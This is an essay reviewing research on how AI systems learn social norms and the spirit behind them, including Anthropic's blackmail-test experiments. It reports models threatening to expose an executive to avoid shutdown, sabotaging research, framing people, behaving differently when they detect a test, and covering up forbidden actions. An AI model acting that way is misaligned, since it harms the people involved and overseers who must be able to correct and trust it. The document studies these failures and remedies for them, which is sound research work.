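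Olson and Forbus gave the system 100 sentences that expressed norms and 135 that did not. It recognised all 100 and wrongly found norms in four of the others. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. Most of these questions asked for the content of the sentences in another form, so they test whether the system understood what it was taught, not whether it could apply it in a new situation.

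A system that believes what its teachers say can also learn bad norms from them. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) therefore adds a moral reasoner that decides which of other people's norms to adopt.

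## Language models and the purpose behind a norm

Even a well-taught robot will have to apply norms in situations its teachers never mentioned. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz (2023) argue that this requires understanding a norm's purpose, which they call its spirit, and that neither examples of behaviour nor human ratings can convey it. Language models are a good test of this argument because they have no built-in concept of a norm but train on more writing about how people should behave than anyone could read in a lifetime.

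### Obeying the letter of a rule

A driver who keeps waiting at a red light that is broken and never turns green obeys the rule but misses its purpose, which is to regulate traffic and prevent harm. Arnold and Scheutz give many examples of this kind. If a plate of cookies has a sign that reads "Take One", somebody could invite colleagues to take one each, then carry off the plate with everything still on it and claim not to have taken more than one cookie. A shopper could bring twelve giant cases of bottles to the line for "12 items or less".

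The shopper has not broken the rule, so the people behind are more likely to roll their eyes than to complain. This is a problem for a learner that relies on clear sanctions, like the newcomer in the apple example.

Sometimes the purpose of one norm requires breaking another. People rarely push strangers, so a robot that learns by watching people will hardly ever see anyone do it. The robot should still push a distracted pedestrian out of the way of a truck. Arnold and Scheutz argue that a robot trained by inverse reinforcement learning would have no incentive to do so, because the reward it inferred would probably not include the pedestrian's safety.

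The purpose also determines how far an exception extends. When paramedics enter a library, nobody expects them to be silent, and people in the office and bookstore they pass through on their way out should make room for them too. But an electrician making a critical repair to the building's wiring can keep working. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023) describes the general difficulty that an autonomous agent must respect norms but also deviate from them when blind compliance would make things worse.

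A robot that accepts exceptions to its norms is easier to manipulate. People who break norms often claim that nobody will be harmed or that they serve a higher purpose, and a robot that believed every such claim would in effect have no norms. Arnold and Scheutz therefore want the robot to be able to discuss its reasons, within limits that its designers make clear.

### How many ratings would it take?

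Developers usually teach language models how to behave partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. A common formula is

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

The language model then trains to produce answers with high scores.

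A reward model's score does not include people's reasons for preferring an action. Suppose that people compare waiting in a queue with walking straight to the front. Half of them imagine an ordinary shop, and half imagine that someone at the front has collapsed. The votes split evenly, so the reward model gives both actions the same score, which is wrong in either situation. Arnold and Scheutz similarly object that people who rate difficult cases may disagree too much to reveal a clear preference, and that there may be no sensible way to rank two equally bad actions.

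Designers can describe each situation fully, but then they need ratings for many situations. Arnold and Scheutz ask whether it would take 100, 1,000 or more to teach a robot "wait for your turn".

The answer depends on what the learner already knows. Twenty yes-or-no facts that could matter, such as whether an alarm is ringing, combine into 2^20 situations, or about a million. A learner that treated each situation separately would need a rating for every one, but a learner that understood that queues exist to share access fairly could infer most of the ratings from a handful. This is the earlier point about inductive bias. The question is serious for a robot that learns norms from ratings alone, but less so for a language model, which has been trained on a lot of text about queues before anyone rates its answers. Arnold and Scheutz considered such models too, and expected feedback to bring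 only incremental improvements.

### A four-step design

Arnold and Scheutz propose a hybrid that learns explicit norms and uses ordinary reinforcement learning only at the end. Their example is a stranger who asks for directions:

1. The system learns to recognise the context. People ask for directions in hotel lobbies, in car parks and by phone, so no physical feature is common to every case. What the cases share is that one person wants to know the way and another may be able to tell them. The system could start with a detailed description of the first case and drop details as it meets others, or it could ask someone for a definition.
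2. It learns which norms apply and represents them explicitly, ideally in a formal language. One norm would be that if someone wants to know the way and you know it, you ought to tell them.
3. It learns which of the applicable norms to follow when they conflict. In an emergency, for example, sending one more person to a crowded exit might make things worse.
4. It learns which of the remaining actions best achieves its goal.

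They believe that only the last step has a known solution, and call the others open research problems.

This design would let people inspect and correct the norms. If a shop manager says that an aisle is unsafe after a spill, a robot with an explicit concept of safety can change its cleaning route at once. A robot that has learned only which actions go with which situations might have to practise first.

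But no step in the design records what a norm is for. Arnold and Scheutz handle exceptions by requiring the context to be "normal", which would exclude cases such as a robber asking how to get out of a mall. A system that could tell which contexts are normal would already understand most of the norm's purpose. They also admit that adding qualifications to a rule may never capture its spirit, and this applies both to rules a machine has learned and to rules people have written.

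### Appropriate behaviour as pattern completion

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, start from the opposite assumption and model a person as having something like a language model in the brain. The person's situation, role and memories form a sequence, and the brain samples a likely continuation, much as a language model continues a text. Leibo and colleagues call this predictive pattern completion. Someone who enters a church may lower their voice without consulting a rule or calculating a reward, because that is how such scenes usually continue in their culture. Leibo and colleagues present this as a useful model, not as a claim about how the brain really works.

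In their theory, a behaviour is a norm if a community conventionally approves of it or disapproves of the alternative, and the convention extends to strangers. Some norms are explicit, such as laws and proverbs, which people can state in words. Others are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Nobody can state these precisely, although people agree on when someone has broken one. Implicit norms are a problem for Arnold and Scheutz's second step, because a system that stores norms in a formal language may have no exact rule to store. Arnold and Scheutz also allow for storing norms as numerical representations of natural language, which would bring their hybrid closer to a language model.

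Leibo and colleagues illustrate how much has changed with a 2016 example of a cleaning robot that should throw away a stray candy wrapper but keep a stray phone. Researchers then thought it would be hard to write a reward that captured such common sense. A language model already represents the fact that a phone probably belongs to someone, so its user can simply tell it to act as a human janitor would. Leibo and colleagues argue that when such systems fail, they more often do so because they fail to stay in the role they are supposed to play. One example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to act against its safety training.

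The theory explains how a learner could behave well without a built-in concept of a norm. It also predicts that the learner will have trouble where the culture offers no pattern to complete, or a bad one. The learner can draw on many stories and driving manuals for the broken traffic light, but a norm that a hospital ward adopted last week is harder to learn because there are few if any examples of it.

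### Predicting what people approve of

Delphi was an early attempt to learn moral judgement from text. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained a network on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations and released it in 2021. It handled many ordinary cases well, but users found that it could approve of genocide if they added that it would make everybody happy. A later version combined the network with explicit moral rules, such as one against killing. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, called the original Delphi a purely "bottom-up" system, whose moral beliefs depend entirely on its training data.

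General language models have since become very good at predicting everyday judgements. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or singing in an elevator. 555 Americans had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the researchers asked language models to estimate each scenario's average rating.

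GPT-4.5's estimates were, on average, 0.68 points away from the group's average, closer than those of any of the 555 people. People could answer only in whole numbers, and when the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's estimates in the same way, it still beat 99.6 per cent of the people. With the same rounding, three other models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, beat between 96 and 99 per cent.

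The comparison favours the models because people were giving their own ratings, not predicting the average. Suppose five people rate an action 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The average is 5, and their ratings miss it by 1.2 points on average, even if they all know what the others think. A model that answers 5 makes no error. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard, not a personal taste, which is partly true. They agree, though, that future work could also ask people to predict the average. The models' errors are still small enough to show that a system can learn a great deal about a culture's norms from text.

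All four models rated mumbling at the movies between two and three points too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people saw mumbling as the least disturbing way to talk there, while the models relied on the word's bad reputation. If so, their ratings did not reflect the norm's purpose, which is to let others enjoy the film. Three models also rated reading in church too low, perhaps because they did not connect it with hymns and scripture, but GPT-5 rated it too high. GPT-4.5 was almost five points off on waving to a friend in one's own room, but no later model was off by much more than one. Strimling and colleagues think the errors the models shared may reveal a limit of learning from text. Those errors could also come from similar training data, or from short phrases that people and models interpret differently.

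These ratings all came from the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) describes a similar test in which four models predicted how people in other societies would rate behaviour. The models made everyday norms look more alike across societies than they are, and got some of the differences wrong. A care robot that relied on such a model might therefore treat its norms as more universal than they are.

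A robot also has to notice which norms matter in what it sees. *EgoNormia* (2025) tests this with videos filmed from the point of view of the person acting. Models that could recognise objects and reason well in the abstract still did worse than people, mainly because they misjudged which behaviour was sensible or gave priority to the wrong norm. Errors of priority belong to Arnold and Scheutz's third step. Retrieving relevant information for the model improved results, even on videos unlike those in the benchmark. The videos had no sound, so the test leaves out tone of voice. The models date from early 2025, so the results are little guide to the best systems of late 2026.

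### Training on actions, reasons and stories

A model may know a norm and break it anyway. Anthropic found this in a test where a model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that Kyle, an executive, is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose Kyle up to 96 per cent of the time. Models that made the threat often admitted that it could count as blackmail, but reasoned that their assigned goal was more important.

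Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of preventing such behaviour. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, whose training text predated any publication of the test. The model at first misbehaved 22 per cent of the time in three dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy, training Claude on similar dilemmas, but it barely helped. They had generated tens of thousands of dilemmas and kept about 10,000 answers in which Claude did nothing wrong. They then produced new answers with an extra instruction, for example to value honesty and leave important decisions to humans, and removed the instruction before training. Claude acted no better in the new answers, since it had already behaved well in the old ones, but it now explained its actions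 in terms of its values. Training on these answers worked much better.

Finally, they tried dilemmas faced by a user rather than by Claude. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asked Claude for advice. Claude wrote an answer and then revised it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. In these examples Claude only talked to the user, whereas in the tests it had to act.

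| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, revised to fit the constitution | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
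| Advice to users, without the final revision | not stated | 19% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. The model trained on advice did best, and training on test-like dilemmas did not improve the results. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

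Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 too was trained on dilemmas like the test, so its score is weak evidence that it would behave well elsewhere. The scores of Opus 4.5 and later models are better evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues then taught models the constitution itself. They started with a base model, which can continue text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant, and trained it on generated documents about Claude's values and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Models learned the facts in the constitution better from documents than from question-and-answer chats. Many of the stories narrated a character's thoughts in ordinary difficult conversations, including how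 it set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism. Adding about 12,000 of these stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues are not sure whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

They also found that variety helps even when it seems irrelevant. Behaviour in the test dilemmas improved a little faster when they added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises that never required the tools.

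### What the reasons may have changed

These results support half of Arnold and Scheutz's argument. Examples of correct behaviour had little effect on their own, even when they closely resembled the test, but adding reasons made a large difference. However, the reasons were in ordinary English, and Claude had no separate store of formal norms or module to choose among them, so this much progress did not require a hybrid.

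The stories also fit Leibo and colleagues' theory. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does, with an AI that fights for its survival. In a related test, which gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. If they are right, training on better stories may have taught the model few new principles and mostly changed which familiar character it expects an AI to be, and so which role it plays.

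The experiments don't settle which explanation is right. The revised advice contained better reasons, but it may also have been clearer, more consistent or closer to the constitution in its conclusions. A cleaner test would keep the same advice and remove only the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why the methods work, and that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

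Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging about Anthropic's experience in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

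By contrast, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on larger models. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers designed with up to eight hours each.

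These findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose problems that public benchmarks already measure, and Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over from advice to action. Lindsey was judging how training usually turns out, including in situations nobody had prepared a test for. These situations matter most to Arnold and Scheutz, who define the spirit of a norm by how it applies to unforeseen cases. Teaching reasons seems to generalize more widely than teaching actions, but developers still can't rely on it.

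### Acting well and giving the real reason

A norm learner has to predict what people would approve of, act accordingly, and give the reasons that actually led to its action. These abilities are easy to confuse. Strimling and colleagues measured only prediction. In the blackmail test, the models recognised the objection to blackmail and blackmailed anyway, which shows that good prediction doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

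Among Kutasov and colleagues' experimental models, those that answered open questions in line with the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had not simply memorised it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap. A model may therefore be able to recite the constitution without adopting it, as a person can with an employer's code of conduct.

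Reasons are the hardest to check, because a good explanation of an action need not describe the process that produced it. After training on advice, one model discussed five responses to Kyle's plan, rejected blackmail as a violation of privacy and integrity, and accepted the shutdown. Its answer reads like that of someone who has understood the norm, but Kutasov and colleagues studied explanations written for the user, with the model's separate reasoning mode switched off.

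*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to look for information that a model represents internally but does not state. One copy of the model turns the numbers inside the original into an English description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain useful information. In Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the internal numbers apparently represented the situation as a test, but the model's output did not mention this. A model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test may behave differently in a real hospital. The descriptions can be wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods.

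This kind of check is becoming more important. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes.

Arnold and Scheutz's hybrid has an advantage here. If a robot chooses its actions by consulting a list of explicit norms, a record of the norms it used is a true account of that choice. But the record doesn't explain how the robot assessed the situation. If a neural network classified a patient's condition as an emergency, the record would show which norm the robot then followed, but not why the network classified the condition that way.

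### Are taught principles top-down concepts?

Arnold and Scheutz think a system should have an explicit concept to organise its perceptions, rather than having to extract one from rewards. They compare norms to doorstops, which come in many shapes. Someone who knows what a doorstop is for can tell whether an unfamiliar object would work as one. Marcus makes a very similar case for top-down concepts, which are in place before the data and organise them.

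A principle that Claude learns from a document can play this role. The principle is top-down relative to the new situation because Claude has it before encountering Kyle and it helps determine which facts matter. Claude then treats Kyle's affair as private information that it should not use against him, rather than as a way to avoid the shutdown.

The principle that one should not use private information to coerce people is useless to a learner that cannot already tell private information from public, or a threat from a request. A network with random weights could not understand Anthropic's constitution for Claude at all. Claude could learn from it because earlier training on text had given it some grasp of these concepts. In Marcus's formula, both the text and the constitution belong in *e*, experience, and Anthropic did not have to build in a concept of privacy or coercion.

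Marcus could reply that people were able to write the text only because they were born with concepts such as agent and intention. This may be true of the people who produced the training data, but it doesn't show that the network started with those concepts. The experiments therefore support the claim that concepts learned earlier can guide behaviour in new cases, but not the claim that designers have to supply those concepts before learning begins.

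Anthropic wants Claude to recognise the intention behind its specific guidelines, which is close to what Arnold and Scheutz mean by the spirit of a norm. Explaining that intention in words is much easier than programming it, but the explanation only helps to the extent that the learner already understands the words.

### Learning bad norms

Olson's example of a system that picked up bad norms is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within 15 hours it had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer", but had also said that it loved feminism. Microsoft took it down the same day. Olson argues that a system that gets all its norms from data can be right about morality only by luck, because different data would have taught it the opposite.

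Olson thinks removing bad examples is not enough, because people will always produce more. He wants a system to test what it learns against a few basic moral principles, such as the value of a human being. The system could then treat a hateful message as evidence of what some people believe, but not of what it should do. Predicting a norm is again different from adopting it, since a model that predicted ratings as well as GPT-4.5 did would predict a cruel consensus as accurately as a kind one.

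Olson proposes a test based on research with children. The research suggests that even young children treat hitting someone as wrong whatever an authority says, but accept that an authority can change a dress code. In the test, a system would first learn ordinary judgements and then train on the same judgements reversed. It should keep its moral judgements and change its conventional ones. A system that copies its latest data would reverse every judgement, scoring 100 per cent on conventions and zero on morality. One that never changed its judgements would get the opposite scores. Only a system that could tell moral judgements from conventional ones would do well on both.

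Somebody still has to choose the basic principles. Olson takes seriously the objection that this merely gives the programmers more authority than the system's other teachers, but replies only that very abstract principles should depend less on any one society. The line between morality and convention can also be unclear. Arnold and Scheutz mention a related worry that robots following existing norms may help preserve oppressive ones. They answer that people who want to change norms often rely on other norms to do it.

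If Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the blackmail results is correct, the results are an example of Olson's problem. In their account, Claude had learned from fiction how a threatened AI behaves, and it behaved the same way. Their remedy was to train on more text, this time about AIs that behave well. Olson would say that the model was now lucky to have good trainers. He explicitly rejects training on good data as a sufficient safeguard, because later data could override it.

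They did check whether the improvement lasted, and models that began with the constitutional documents kept their lead through a further round of reinforcement learning. But that round was also meant to make models less harmful. Olson's test would instead train them on thousands of examples in which blackmail is the right thing to do.
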